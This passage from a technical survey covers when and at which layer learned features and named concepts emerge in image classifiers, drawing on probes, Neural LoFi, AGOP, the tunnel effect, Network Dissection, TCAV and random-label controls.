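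Stephenson and colleagues supported this result with an intervention in which they reset a single layer of the fully trained network to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer returned test accuracy to more than 90 per cent of its peak, even though the three layers above it kept their final weights.

Stephenson and colleagues' explanation is that random labels contribute almost nothing to the average update near the start of training. If images labelled "frog" have no features in common, their effects on the weights cancel. The noise floor in the spectral theory is what remains after the same kind of cancellation. Weak gradients in the early layers do not explain the result, since the gradients there did not vanish.

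Memorised details come from particular training images and won't recur in a fresh sample. If they collect in the last layers, two networks trained on different images will have less similar representations in those layers, even when both have learned the same concept. An overlap test that covers the whole representation could then wrongly suggest that the concept emerged late. Restricting the test to directions that predict the labels of new images would reduce the problem.

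Researchers dispute whether memorisation is confined to late layers. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) cites work by Maini and colleagues (2023), who reset and retrained individual layers and searched for the neurons that matter most to a memorised image. Maini and colleagues found small sets of these neurons scattered across the layers, and their locations varied with the task and the architecture. The two findings may be compatible, because a few neurons in an early layer could store the exception for one mislabelled image without visibly moving the clouds of points that represent 100 classes.

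### Settling from the bottom up

The best-known result on the order in which layers settle comes from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which compared each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. It found that networks "broadly converge bottom up", with early layers reaching their final form first.

The method treats each neuron as the list of its outputs over a set of images, and a layer as the space that these lists span. It first uses singular value decomposition to discard the directions with little variance, then uses canonical correlation analysis to find the linear combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate most strongly with linear combinations in the other. The comparison doesn't depend on how the information is distributed over individual neurons, so it avoids the problem of swapped and rotated channels that affected the layer-2 overlaps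 on CIFAR-10.

Part of the bottom-up order follows from how a network is built. Changing the weights of layer 1 alters the activations of every layer above it, while changing those of layer 5 does not affect the activations of layers 1 to 4. The representation at layer 5 can hardly settle while layer 1 is still changing. Early layers also start closer to their trained state. According to Sharon and Dar, an earlier comparison of trained and untrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 found a similarity slightly above 0.8 at the first layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A layer that starts at 0.8 will look nearly finished before one that starts at 0.2, even if both cover the remaining distance at the same rate.

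Comparing weights can give the opposite order. When Stephenson and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training, early layers needed weights from later in training than other layers did to preserve accuracy on the training images. By this measure, early layers settled last. But this test is also biased, in the other direction, because restoring old weights in layer 1 changes the input to every later layer, and those layers have adapted to the new weights. Neither measure isolates how quickly a layer learns its own part of the task.

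Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to converge faster. They attribute this to shallower layers sitting in flatter minima, where the loss changes slowly as the weights move. The gradient at one step is then a good guide to the gradient at the next, so training progresses more steadily. They add that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which vary slowly as the input changes. This fits other evidence that networks learn such parts first. The explanation concerns optimisation and would hold even if every layer needed the same number of images.

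### Comparing a layer with itself

Sharon and Dar compared each layer with itself at many pairs of time points, instead of using the finished network as the standard. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set), continuing long after it had fitted every training image.

One of their two measures, centred kernel alignment, tests whether the layer represents the same pairs of images as similar at both times. For the other, they trained a separate linear probe on the layer at each time point, then checked how often two probes gave the same answer on a large set of artificial images. They made these images by taking 2,500 points from each of 500 planes through the space of possible images, with each plane passing through three training photographs. Two layers can have quite different activations and still support the same answers, so the probe comparison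 more directly measures what a layer has learned about the task.

Kernel alignment for the first layer stayed high throughout training, which alone would suggest that the layer changed little. The probes' outputs varied more, which indicates that the layer's task-related content changed substantially while its overall geometry did not.

The first layer did not always stay settled. With Adam, a popular training method that rescales the step for each weight, the layer's representation drifted back late in training until it was more similar to a random, untrained layer than to its own state when the network generalised well. By the probe measure, this return was temporary. The drift occurred only in sufficiently wide networks. It did not occur with plain stochastic gradient descent, and it vanished when Sharon and Dar effectively switched off Adam's rescaling. The order in which layers appear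 to settle thus depends on the optimiser, the architecture and when in training the layers are measured. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the layers changed together.

Directions within a layer can also settle at different times. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and projected the activations from every epoch onto the principal components of the finished network's activations. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some lower-variance components did not stabilise until the last. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late groups in this way.

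If each neuron mixes many components, it contains some directions that settle early and some that settle late, so the neurons' histories look alike. This would explain the lack of order among neurons, and it supports searching for directions rather than single units. But the components that settle within an epoch could represent brightness or contrast. One epoch of ImageNet is also more than a million photographs, too many to give a useful upper limit on how many images the leading components need.

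### Why order in time is not order in sample size

In the spectral theory, how fast gradient descent learns a direction depends on the direction's correlation with the label, ρ. The number of images needed to learn it is roughly (r/ρ)²D, where r is the largest remaining variance and D is the effective dimension of its layer. Because of differences in r and D, a direction that is learned faster than another can still need more images.

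Suppose that layer 1 has 5,000 directions of variance 1, and its best direction has ρ = 0.5. Layer 2 has 100 directions of variance 1, and its best has ρ = 0.25. With plenty of data, the layer-1 direction grows twice as fast and settles first. But its predicted threshold is 4 × 2,500 = 10,000 images, while the predicted threshold for the layer-2 direction, given a good input, is only 16 × 50 = 800. A researcher who followed training on 50,000 images would see layer 1 settle first, but could not tell from this that the layer-2 direction needs fewer images.

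In the Random Hierarchy Model, all levels become learnable at the same number of training examples, but a network trained on more examples than that could still learn them one after another. Layers could therefore settle from the bottom up even if their sample-size thresholds are identical.

During the first epoch, each training step uses new images, so the number of steps shows how many images were enough for a direction to appear. With 128 images per step, a network has seen 5,120 different images after 40 steps. If a direction is already clear by then, 5,120 images are enough to find it. A direction that appears only after ten epochs may need many images, or it may need many passes over a few. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires training on fewer images for as long as it takes.

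### How closely Neural LoFi follows gradient descent

The theory's thresholds apply to trained networks only if gradient descent finds similar directions. Dandi and colleagues tested this with a subspace recovery score, which they computed on the animal-or-vehicle task for each hidden layer of a fully connected network with four such layers. They passed 10,000 test images through the network and took the eight strongest features of each layer. They then measured the overlap O between the space that these features span and the space of the features that Neural LoFi selects for the same layer. The score is

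(O at time t − O at the start) / (1 − O at the start).

An untrained layer scores 0, and a layer whose eight strongest features all lie within the Neural LoFi space scores 1. If the overlap starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.65, the score is 0.5. Subtracting the starting value matters because random features of the same photographs already have something in common. (The May 2026 version of the paper measured alignment differently from the September version described here, so scores from the two are not comparable.)

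When Dandi and colleagues trained the layers one at a time, the scores rose in steps, with each layer moving towards its Neural LoFi features during its own training and staying roughly where it was afterwards. When they trained all the layers together, these clean steps disappeared. The steps partly reflect the one-at-a-time schedule, since a frozen layer cannot change, but each layer's movement towards the predicted features is informative.

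This supports Neural LoFi as a description of training one layer at a time and, more weakly, of joint training, the usual method. The score can't confirm individual directions, because Neural LoFi keeps 20 features at the first layer and 80 at the fourth, and the network's eight could lie anywhere within that larger space. A curve over training steps also doesn't show how many images a direction requires.

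In a comparison that included convolutional networks, Neural LoFi's test error matched or beat that of gradient descent when there were few training images or few training steps. Ordinary backpropagation overtook it as data and training time increased, and did so sooner than training one layer at a time. But the comparison at early steps favours Neural LoFi because its readout is fully fitted from the start, while gradient descent is still adjusting everything at once. Networks with similar error rates can also have different features.

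### Later layers change what earlier ones can find

In joint training, information also flows backwards. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to include this effect.

The original derivation assumes that the layers above are still untrained, so that a neuron's influence on the output is the same for every image. This is no longer true once the later layers have learned something. A neuron that detects fur may strongly affect the output when a later layer has detected an ear, and have very little effect otherwise. In the average that determines the neuron's update, each image then has weight y × s, where y is the label and s is the response of the later layers to that image. The earlier layers are in effect trained on the labels y × s instead of y.

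Recomputing the label-weighted covariance with a new label can reveal a hidden direction, as an invented example shows. Let a, b and c be independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be y = c + abc. The linear component finds c, because y × c averages 1, but gives no weight to a or b. The label-weighted covariance of the three features is zero in every entry, so Neural LoFi discards a and b, however many images it has. If a later layer responds to c, the new label is y × c = 1 + ab. The average product of this label with ab is 1, so recomputing the covariance reveals a and b.

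The extended method, BackLoFi, first builds a network with the original procedure, then works from the top down. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it looks for a lower feature and an upper response whose product correlates as strongly as possible with the label, although neither needs to predict the label alone. It adds these lower features to the layer, adds the connections that pass them upwards, and refits the readout at the end. It may make several of these passes.

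Dandi and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial hierarchy in which the first layer has some features that are visible to the original statistic and others that are hidden from it. BackLoFi recovered both kinds, and the original method only the visible ones. Joint gradient descent and layer-by-layer gradient descent differed in the same way. In their main example with d inputs, the visible features need on the order of d².⁵ samples and the hidden ones d³. With d = 100 and constants of 1, that is 100,000 and a million. (The second figure depends on an estimate of how strong the backward signal is.)

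The first layer in this example has no single emergence point. It learns some directions, the second layer builds on them, and only then can the first layer learn the rest. We therefore can't say which layer learns first, although we can still ask that question about each direction. For the same reason, a jointly trained network may contain a direction that a forward-only statistic, such as the label-weighted covariance, fails to find.

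On the animal-or-vehicle version of CIFAR-10, BackLoFi had a lower test error than the original Neural LoFi at every training set size, in both fully connected and convolutional networks of the same width. The largest gains came with little data. A convolutional BackLoFi network trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the test error of an original Neural LoFi network trained on 50,000. With 500 images, its error was two points lower than that of gradient descent on the same architecture. The fully connected version matched gradient descent up to 5,000 images. On the largest training sets, gradient descent did better, and BackLoFi closed about half of the gap between it and the original method.

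A simplified backward signal with only a few numbers per image worked almost as well as the exact one. Dandi and colleagues conclude that, over most of the range, a few coupled pairs of features per layer account for what joint training adds. The error rates are consistent with that, but they don't show that gradient descent finds the same pairs. The researchers also chose the settings for all methods by test error, so the absolute error rates are somewhat optimistic.

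The tenfold reduction in images also matters for interpreting the thresholds measured with the original method. If feedback from higher layers makes useful directions available sooner, those thresholds may be too high for ordinary networks. The error may also differ between layers, since the top layer has no hidden layer above it to provide feedback. No formula yet predicts emergence under joint training, but Dandi and colleagues suggest that one could be derived by tracking the noise in the paired correlations as the layers change.

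### Reading directions from the gradient

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) extracts directions from a trained network, whereas the methods so far either predict directions from the data or compare whole representations. For each image, one calculates the gradient of the network's output with respect to the representation at some layer, then takes the outer product of this gradient with itself. One averages the resulting matrices over images and, in a convolutional layer, over positions as well. The leading eigenvectors of the averaged matrix are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

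In the four-image example with two channels, the readout had weights of −0.8 and 0.6. Its gradient is (−0.8, 0.6) for every image, so the AGOP's only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue lies along that direction. The high-variance direction that might represent brightness has an eigenvalue of zero, although ordinary covariance ranks it first. The AGOP also detects directions that affect the output only through their square, which linear probes miss. If the output is the square of a feature, the gradient points along that feature's direction. Its sign varies between images, but the sign cancels in the outer product.

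Interest in the AGOP grew from its observed similarity to the structure of the weights. In 2023, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the AGOP of a layer's input patches correlates highly with the covariance of the layer's filters. High correlations need a baseline, because two matrices close to the identity correlate strongly even though neither favors any direction. Both have nearly equal values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. The filter covariance of a wide layer with random weights is close to the identity, so the informative measure is the increase in correlation during training, or the agreement between leading eigenvectors.

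The AGOP can also be used in a learning method called a recursive feature machine, which fits a predictor with a fixed kernel, computes its AGOP, uses the result to give more weight to the important directions, and fits again. The dispute over data needs is about this procedure. Dandi and colleagues argue that it needs too many samples on hierarchical tasks, because the first predictor must capture part of the target before its gradients are informative. In the two-stage Gaussian task, a fixed kernel needs about d⁴ samples to do this, while Neural LoFi needs about d².⁵.

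They derive a related limit for a simpler quadratic task, where the share of the AGOP features that lies in the correct subspace vanishes below about d² samples. They say only that the same mechanism "suggests" the larger figure for the deep version of the procedure on the hierarchical task. These critics also developed a competing method.

It does not apply to the AGOP of a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, because such a network is already a good predictor. One could train networks on subsets of the training data of different sizes and compute the AGOP at each layer. One could compare the eigenvectors directly at the first layer, because every network receives the same pixels, but at deeper layers one would have to compare features instead, as in the overlap test.

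## Linear probes and named concepts, layer by layer

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a layer by training a linear classifier on that layer's activations. It needs only a trained network and some images labelled for the property. The property does not have to be one of the network's own training labels, so the same method works for "striped" as well as "animal", even if the network was only trained to predict "animal".

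### Readability rises with depth

The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run a set of labelled images through it and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from those activations.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images that neither the network nor the classifier has trained on.
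5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other layers.

Alain and Bengio introduced these classifiers under the name "probes" in 2016. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local solutions. A low score at one layer is therefore unlikely to come from bad luck in training.

Their main example was ResNet-50, trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network has 16 blocks in four stages, and each stage has twice as many channels as the one before. The probes had these error rates on validation images:

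| Stage | Channels | Error at first block | Error at last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Some of this improvement could come from the growing number of channels. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all positions, so probes on later layers had more inputs. A probe on the raw image had an error of 99 per cent, but if they pooled the image in the same way, its only inputs were the image's average red, green and blue values. The number of channels cannot explain all of the improvement, because the error also fell within each stage. In the third stage, it fell by 26 percentage points while the number of channels stayed at 1,024.

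Probe accuracy rises with depth because later layers convert information into a form that a linear decoder can use. The early layers, like the retina, already contain this information, but not in that form. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so it cannot add information about the image. Training directly optimizes linear separability only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio describe the separability of the earlier layers as a by-product.

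Probe scores need to be compared with those from an untrained network, because a probe can score well on a layer that has learned nothing. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the random layers already reduced the probe error from 8 to 2 per cent before training.

### The network's sample size and the probe's

The ResNet-50 results come from one trained network. To test whether concepts emerge as the sample size grows, a researcher would train the same architecture on different numbers of images, n, and probe every layer of each network. But the probe also has a sample size, the number m of labelled images used to fit it. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives the two training sets separate names. Reusing the network's training images for the probe makes m equal to n, which can make a threshold appear where none exists.

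Here is an invented example. Two layers have random filters that never change, so their activations do not depend on n at all. In both, the average animal and the average vehicle are three standard deviations apart along one direction, and the noise is equal and independent in all directions. The best possible linear classifier is right 93 per cent of the time in either layer. Layer A has 100 channels and layer B has 5,000. The probe takes the difference between the average animal and the average vehicle in its training set as its direction. With p channels and m images, half of them animals, its accuracy is about

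Φ( 9 / (2√(9 + 4p/m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4p/m is the noise in the two averages, summed over all channels.

| Images used for the probe | Accuracy, layer A | Accuracy, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 62% |
| 500 | 92% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 89% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 93% |

If we count 90 per cent accuracy as emergence, "animal" emerges at about 120 images in layer A and 6,000 in layer B, even though neither layer has learned anything. Each image count is 1.2 times the number of channels in that layer. Later layers of a convolutional network usually have more channels, so this criterion would tend to make them look slow to learn.

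Testing the probe on the network's own training images causes a different error. A network that has memorised 500 images separates them almost perfectly in its last layers, even if it would not separate new ones, so those layers appear to have learned the concept from very little data.

Both problems disappear if n and m vary separately and each image is used for only one purpose. On CIFAR-10, one could train the networks on up to 25,000 of the training images, fit the probes on up to 25,000 others, and score them on the 10,000 test images. For each network and layer, one would plot accuracy against m. If the curve is flat by m = 25,000, any remaining difference between networks trained on 500 and 5,000 images comes from the networks. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on the accuracy a linear probe could reach.

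The definition of the threshold also matters, because maximum probe accuracy differs between layers. Suppose probe accuracy at layer 1 is 70 per cent before training and 73 per cent after training on all the images. A threshold of 95 per cent of the final accuracy is about 69 per cent, so the layer passes before any training. A better measure is the share of the final improvement over the untrained network that the layer has reached, which starts at zero.

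### The tunnel effect

On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy often stops rising well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed every layer of several architectures and recorded where accuracy first reached 95 per cent of its final value. This happened at layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 and at layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34. They call the layers after that point the tunnel. With a cut-off of 98 per cent, the tunnel in VGG-19 still starts at layer 7, but the one in ResNet-34 starts at layer 29.

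The tunnel compresses the representation. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions whose variance was at least a thousandth of the largest, and in VGG-19 this count fell to about ten, the number of classes. The compression can make information that the training labels do not require hard to read. When the team trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel.

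Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, so a network trained on only two classes, animals and vehicles, might separate ships from trucks best in its middle layers. A poor probe score at the last layer would not rule out a separation in earlier layers.

Newer studies have found similar losses in late layers when the data change. Uselis and Oh fitted probes on images that differed from the network's training set, for example through added noise. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The gap was smaller in vision transformers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that in pretrained transformers, the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

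Not all deep networks have a tunnel, however. For *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They defined the tunnel by the loss of accuracy on other datasets and found strong tunnels in 39 networks, medium or weak ones in 21, and practically none in four. Every network trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel. More classes, higher resolution, and random cropping and flipping of the training images all weakened it. Most of the widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset had no tunnel.

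The definition also affects where the tunnel begins. In one 17-layer network trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, probes for the training classes reached 95 per cent of their final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9.

Researchers disagree about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the early layers from the first stage with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first five classes stayed at about 92 per cent. Harun and colleagues tried the same with ResNet-18 on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64 to 38 per cent. A flat probe curve is therefore weak evidence that the layers have nothing left to learn.

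Both papers conclude that the number of training images has little effect on the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, a larger dataset that also has ten classes. In VGG-19, the tunnel started at layer 7 for both datasets, but in ResNet-34 it started at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 17 for CINIC-10. Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on 100, 200, 500 or 700 images from each of 100 classes. This is close to the experiment we need because it varies the number of training images and probes every layer. But their smallest training set had 10,000 images, so the experiment would miss anything that emerges with fewer, and they used the results to measure the strength of the tunnel, not the point at which each layer began to improve.

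### Image size moves the layer

The layer at which a class becomes readable also depends on the size of the image relative to the area that each filter covers. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images at their original size and again after enlarging them. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, but it changed which layers did the work:

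| Image size | Test accuracy | Where probe accuracy improved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 84.6% | Only in the earlier layers |
| 224 × 224 | 92.6% | Evenly across the layers |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 86.8% | Mostly in the later layers |

Richter and colleagues then kept the original image size and replaced the first two layers, which shrink the image, with a single small convolution. The idle layers at the end became useful, and accuracy rose from about 83 to 94.5 per cent. So if "animal" becomes readable at layer 5 in one network and layer 12 in another, the difference may be due to the geometry of their filters. A comparison across sample sizes should keep the architecture and image size fixed.

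The same paper also tests how much of a layer's task information lies in its high-variance directions. The principal component was useless for the task in the four-image example, but the leading components are much more useful in trained networks. Richter and colleagues projected every hidden layer of VGG-19 onto its leading principal components, keeping 1,841 of 5,860 dimensions in total, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change measurably. In a range of similar networks, random subspaces of the same size preserved accuracy less well. But training increases the variance of useful directions, so these results do not justify looking for useful directions among the principal components of an untrained layer or of Neural LoFi's random features.

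### Readable classes and clustered classes

Other studies measure whether images of the same class lie close together, which is a stricter condition than linear separability. In the four-image example, a linear readout classifies all four images correctly, but the dog's nearest neighbour is the ship, at a distance of 10, while the frog is 20 away. The distances depend mostly on the high-variance direction, which a linear probe can ignore.

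In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) took 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and found the 30 nearest neighbours of each one at different layers of ResNet-152. At layer 142, only 10 per cent of the neighbours belonged to the same class as the photograph. By the end of the network, ten or so layers later, 72 per cent did. The other architectures they tested showed a similar late jump.

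At layer 97, the photographs began to fall into two large clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of man-made objects. The clusters matched this division only loosely, with an agreement score of at most 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After layer 142, the clusters split into smaller ones, such as insects, birds and ships, and finally into single classes.

The abrupt change is compatible with the gradual improvement that Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50, because a class can become steadily easier to separate with a linear boundary while the distances between images still depend mostly on other things. Doimo and colleagues used photographs from the networks' training set, so some of the clustering at the end of the network may be memorised. They also note that representations change more smoothly in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no comparable hierarchy of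 classes.

Classes can form tighter clusters without becoming easier for a linear probe to separate. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, and a second one whose last four layers were linear. Any linear probe on a linear layer's output is equivalent to some linear probe on its input, so those four layers could not make the classes more separable. They still pulled images of the same class closer together and pushed different classes apart, much as the nonlinear layers did in the first network.

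Wang and colleagues also proved that, in networks with only linear layers, the spread within each class shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, while the separation between classes grows by a roughly constant amount. The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and have more dimensions than there are training images. This excludes CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. They found approximately the same pattern in nonlinear networks. None of these networks was convolutional, and the probe accuracies were measured on training images, so the experiment is better evidence of how layers compress what they have fitted than of when a concept emerges.

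The layer at which a network settles on its answer varies from image to image, which an average over images doesn't show. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) calculated a "prediction depth" for each image. They classified the image at every layer by a vote among its 30 nearest training images, then found the earliest layer where the result matched the network's final answer and continued to match at every later layer. Clear, typical images had a low prediction depth, and confusing or mislabelled ones had a high depth.

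Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet-18, each on a random 90 per cent of the training data. Almost all the copies gave the same answer for images with a low prediction depth. For images with a high depth, the answer often depended on a copy's training images and random starting weights. Images with a low depth also tended to be learned earlier in training. "Animal" may be settled at layer 3 for one photograph and at layer 15 for another. The subsets in this experiment were all the same size. Repeating it with subsets of 500 or 5,000 images would show whether photographs that need more layers also need more training data.

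### Network Dissection: matching channels with words

All these studies use the dataset's own classes. To find out whether a layer represents "wheel" or "striped", researchers need examples with those labels.

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, matches single channels with labelled regions of images. It uses photographs in which people marked the locations of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, the method finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It then enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the photograph, marks the region above that level, and compares it with the region people labelled as a concept, such as "wheel".

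The agreement score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by their combined area. If a channel marks 40 pixels, the label covers 60 and they share 20, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. The method calculates this over the whole dataset and counts the channel as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. In the networks Bau and colleagues examined, early layers had mostly detectors for colours and textures, and later layers had more for objects and their parts.

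Because the cut-off is low, a "wheel detector" may miss most wheels and respond to other things as well. The method also takes the best match from more than a thousand concepts, so some matches will arise by chance. It examines channels individually, so it would miss a concept that the layer represents only as a direction mixing several channels. Bau and colleagues found that replacing the channels with random mixtures of them reduced the number of detectors, even though the mixtures contained the same information. Individual channels therefore match named concepts more often than random mixtures do, although a concept without its own channel may still be readable from the layer.

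### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

The concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* can point in any direction in activation space. Each comes from a linear probe that separates photographs of a concept, such as "striped", from random photographs, so the warning about the probe's sample size applies here too.

The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") measures whether a concept affects a particular class. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", it is the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

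A single TCAV score can be misleading, most obviously at the last hidden layer. Only a linear readout follows that layer, so a small step along a concept vector changes the output by the same amount for every photograph, and the score must be 0 or 1. In the four-image example, the readout for "animal" has weights of −0.8 and 0.6, so a concept vector along the first channel gives a score of 0 and one along the second gives 1. A randomly chosen vector has an even chance of a score of 1.

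TCAV includes a statistical test because a concept vector can reflect only chance. The analyst fits the concept vector many times, each time with a different set of random photographs, and collects the TCAV scores. For comparison, the analyst also scores vectors that separate one random set from another. The analyst accepts the concept only if its average score differs significantly from that of the random vectors. But the TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely influences the network can score as high as one that dominates its answer. The score also relies on derivatives, which predict the effect of a very small change and can be wrong about a large one.

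Running the test on networks trained on different numbers of images could show how many training images it takes for "zebra" to become sensitive to "striped". The analyst would have to use the same concept photographs for every network. Otherwise "striped" might become significant at n = 5,000 only because the analyst used more photographs of stripes.

### Named concepts during training

In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2023), Park, Lee and colleagues tracked what individual channels respond to as training progresses. Their method, ConceptEvo, describes each channel by the ten photographs that activate it most and can compare channels from different networks. It first maps the channels of a fully trained reference network, placing those that share top photographs near each other. It then gives each photograph a position on the same map, and places channels from other networks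 or epochs at the average position of their top photographs.

To check the map, Park and colleagues showed 260 people groups of six channels, each illustrated by image patches. Five were neighbours on the map and the sixth was random. People could usually tell which channels belonged together. Their answers scored 0.90 for channels from one network and 0.86 for channels from different networks and epochs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

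One channel in an InceptionV3 network first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to bird heads with a dark eye. In a VGG16 network, a channel went from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change raised the score for "bow tie" in 92 per cent of bow-tie photographs. Hands were useful evidence for this class because more than 70 per cent of those photographs showed a person wearing the tie.

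Park and colleagues compared epochs of networks trained on ImageNet, so their results concern training time. The same map could be used to compare networks trained on 500 or 50,000 images, because it relies on shared photographs rather than matching channels. Its main weakness for that purpose is that it depends on a fully trained reference network. A network trained on little data may respond to patterns that the reference network never represents, and the map cannot place these patterns well. The map also uses only ten photographs per channel, which show only the extreme responses.

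A study of 10,000 features in one network gives the broadest evidence on whether simple concepts come first. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used dictionary learning to express the activations of its last hidden layer as combinations of 10,000 directions, about five times the number of channels. They then gave each of these features two scores:

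- **Complexity:** how poorly linear probes can predict the feature's value from the network's layers, averaged over all of them. A feature that is already readable from the first layers has a low score.
- **Lateness:** how poorly linear probes can predict it from the last hidden layer during training, averaged over all epochs. A feature that is readable after one epoch has a low score.

The simplest features responded to things like grass, sky, lines and watermarks, while some of the most complex responded to ears, insect legs and whiskers. More complex features, which need more layers, also tend to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5.

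Some of this correlation may come from the method. A feature that linear probes predict poorly everywhere, perhaps because it is rare, counts as both complex and late. The features also come from the final epoch, so the sample excludes any that were useful early in training and then disappeared. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in lateness, which leaves many complex features that appear early and simple ones that appear late.

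Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of features at each epoch and ranked them by their contribution to the network's output. The top 1 per cent became simpler as training went on. They interpret this as a kind of sedimentation, in which the network gradually moves its most important features to earlier layers. But they extracted the features separately each time, so simpler features may instead have replaced the complex ones at the top of the ranking. If features do move, the layer where a concept is readable depends on the stage of training.

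### What is missing from CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has one class label per image and no labels for parts, textures or colours. Network Dissection needs outlined regions for each concept, so it cannot run on CIFAR-10 without further labelling. Concept vectors need photographs of each concept, which could be borrowed from another collection. But a striped shirt from a high-resolution photograph, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, differs from CIFAR-10 images in sharpness and framing as well as in its stripes. If the random photographs come from CIFAR-10, the classifier may learn to tell the two collections apart instead of learning the concept, so both sets should come from the same source.

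The eigenvectors in the overlap experiment therefore have no names. The patches that most strongly activate an eigenvector may suggest "fur", but testing whether it represents fur requires labelled examples of fur and of similar textures that are not fur.

Two kinds of concept need no new labels. In the animal-or-vehicle task, original classes such as "frog" and "ship" can serve as named concepts to probe for at each layer and sample size. But these are whole objects, so they are of little use for studying the local patterns that the early layers can represent. For those layers, one can calculate properties directly from the pixels, such as average brightness, the dominant colour or the main orientation of the edges in a patch. Concepts in between, such as "wheel", need annotation. Labelling a few thousand images for a handful of parts would be a modest job, and the same labels could be used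 for every network in the comparison. Some parts may be only a few pixels wide at this resolution, so it would be sensible to have two people label each image and drop the concepts on which they often disagree.

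## Control experiments: random labels, untrained networks and control tasks

To interpret a squared overlap of 0.9 or a probe accuracy of 80 per cent, we need to know what the same measurement gives when there is no relevant concept to find. Researchers create that situation by training on random labels, leaving the network untrained, or training a probe to predict something arbitrary.

### Training on random labels

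In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a random label for each photograph, so the labels contained no information about the animals or vehicles shown. The covariance matrix of the trained first-layer filters still had nearly the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the image patches, which means the filters had aligned with the principal components of the patches.

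This follows from symmetry. Suppose the patches follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and we flip the sign of every patch's coordinate along one principal component. The flipped patches have the same distribution as the originals, and random labels are equally likely to be paired with either. The starting weights have no preferred direction, so flipping them also leaves their distribution unchanged. The layer uses only inner products of weights and patches, so gradient descent on flipped patches, from flipped starting weights, produces flipped filters. A filter with weights of 3 and 2 along two components is therefore as likely as one with −3 and 2. The product of the weights along any two components averages zero, so the components are eigenvectors of the filter covariance.

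The proof assumes that patches at different positions are independent, but overlapping patches are not, so the evidence for photographs comes from experiments. The alignment also appeared with real labels in these experiments. Maennel and colleagues' intuition is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the class, so even real labels are close to random relative to the patches the first layer receives.

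To measure misalignment, they take each principal component v of the patches and the filter covariance W, and calculate

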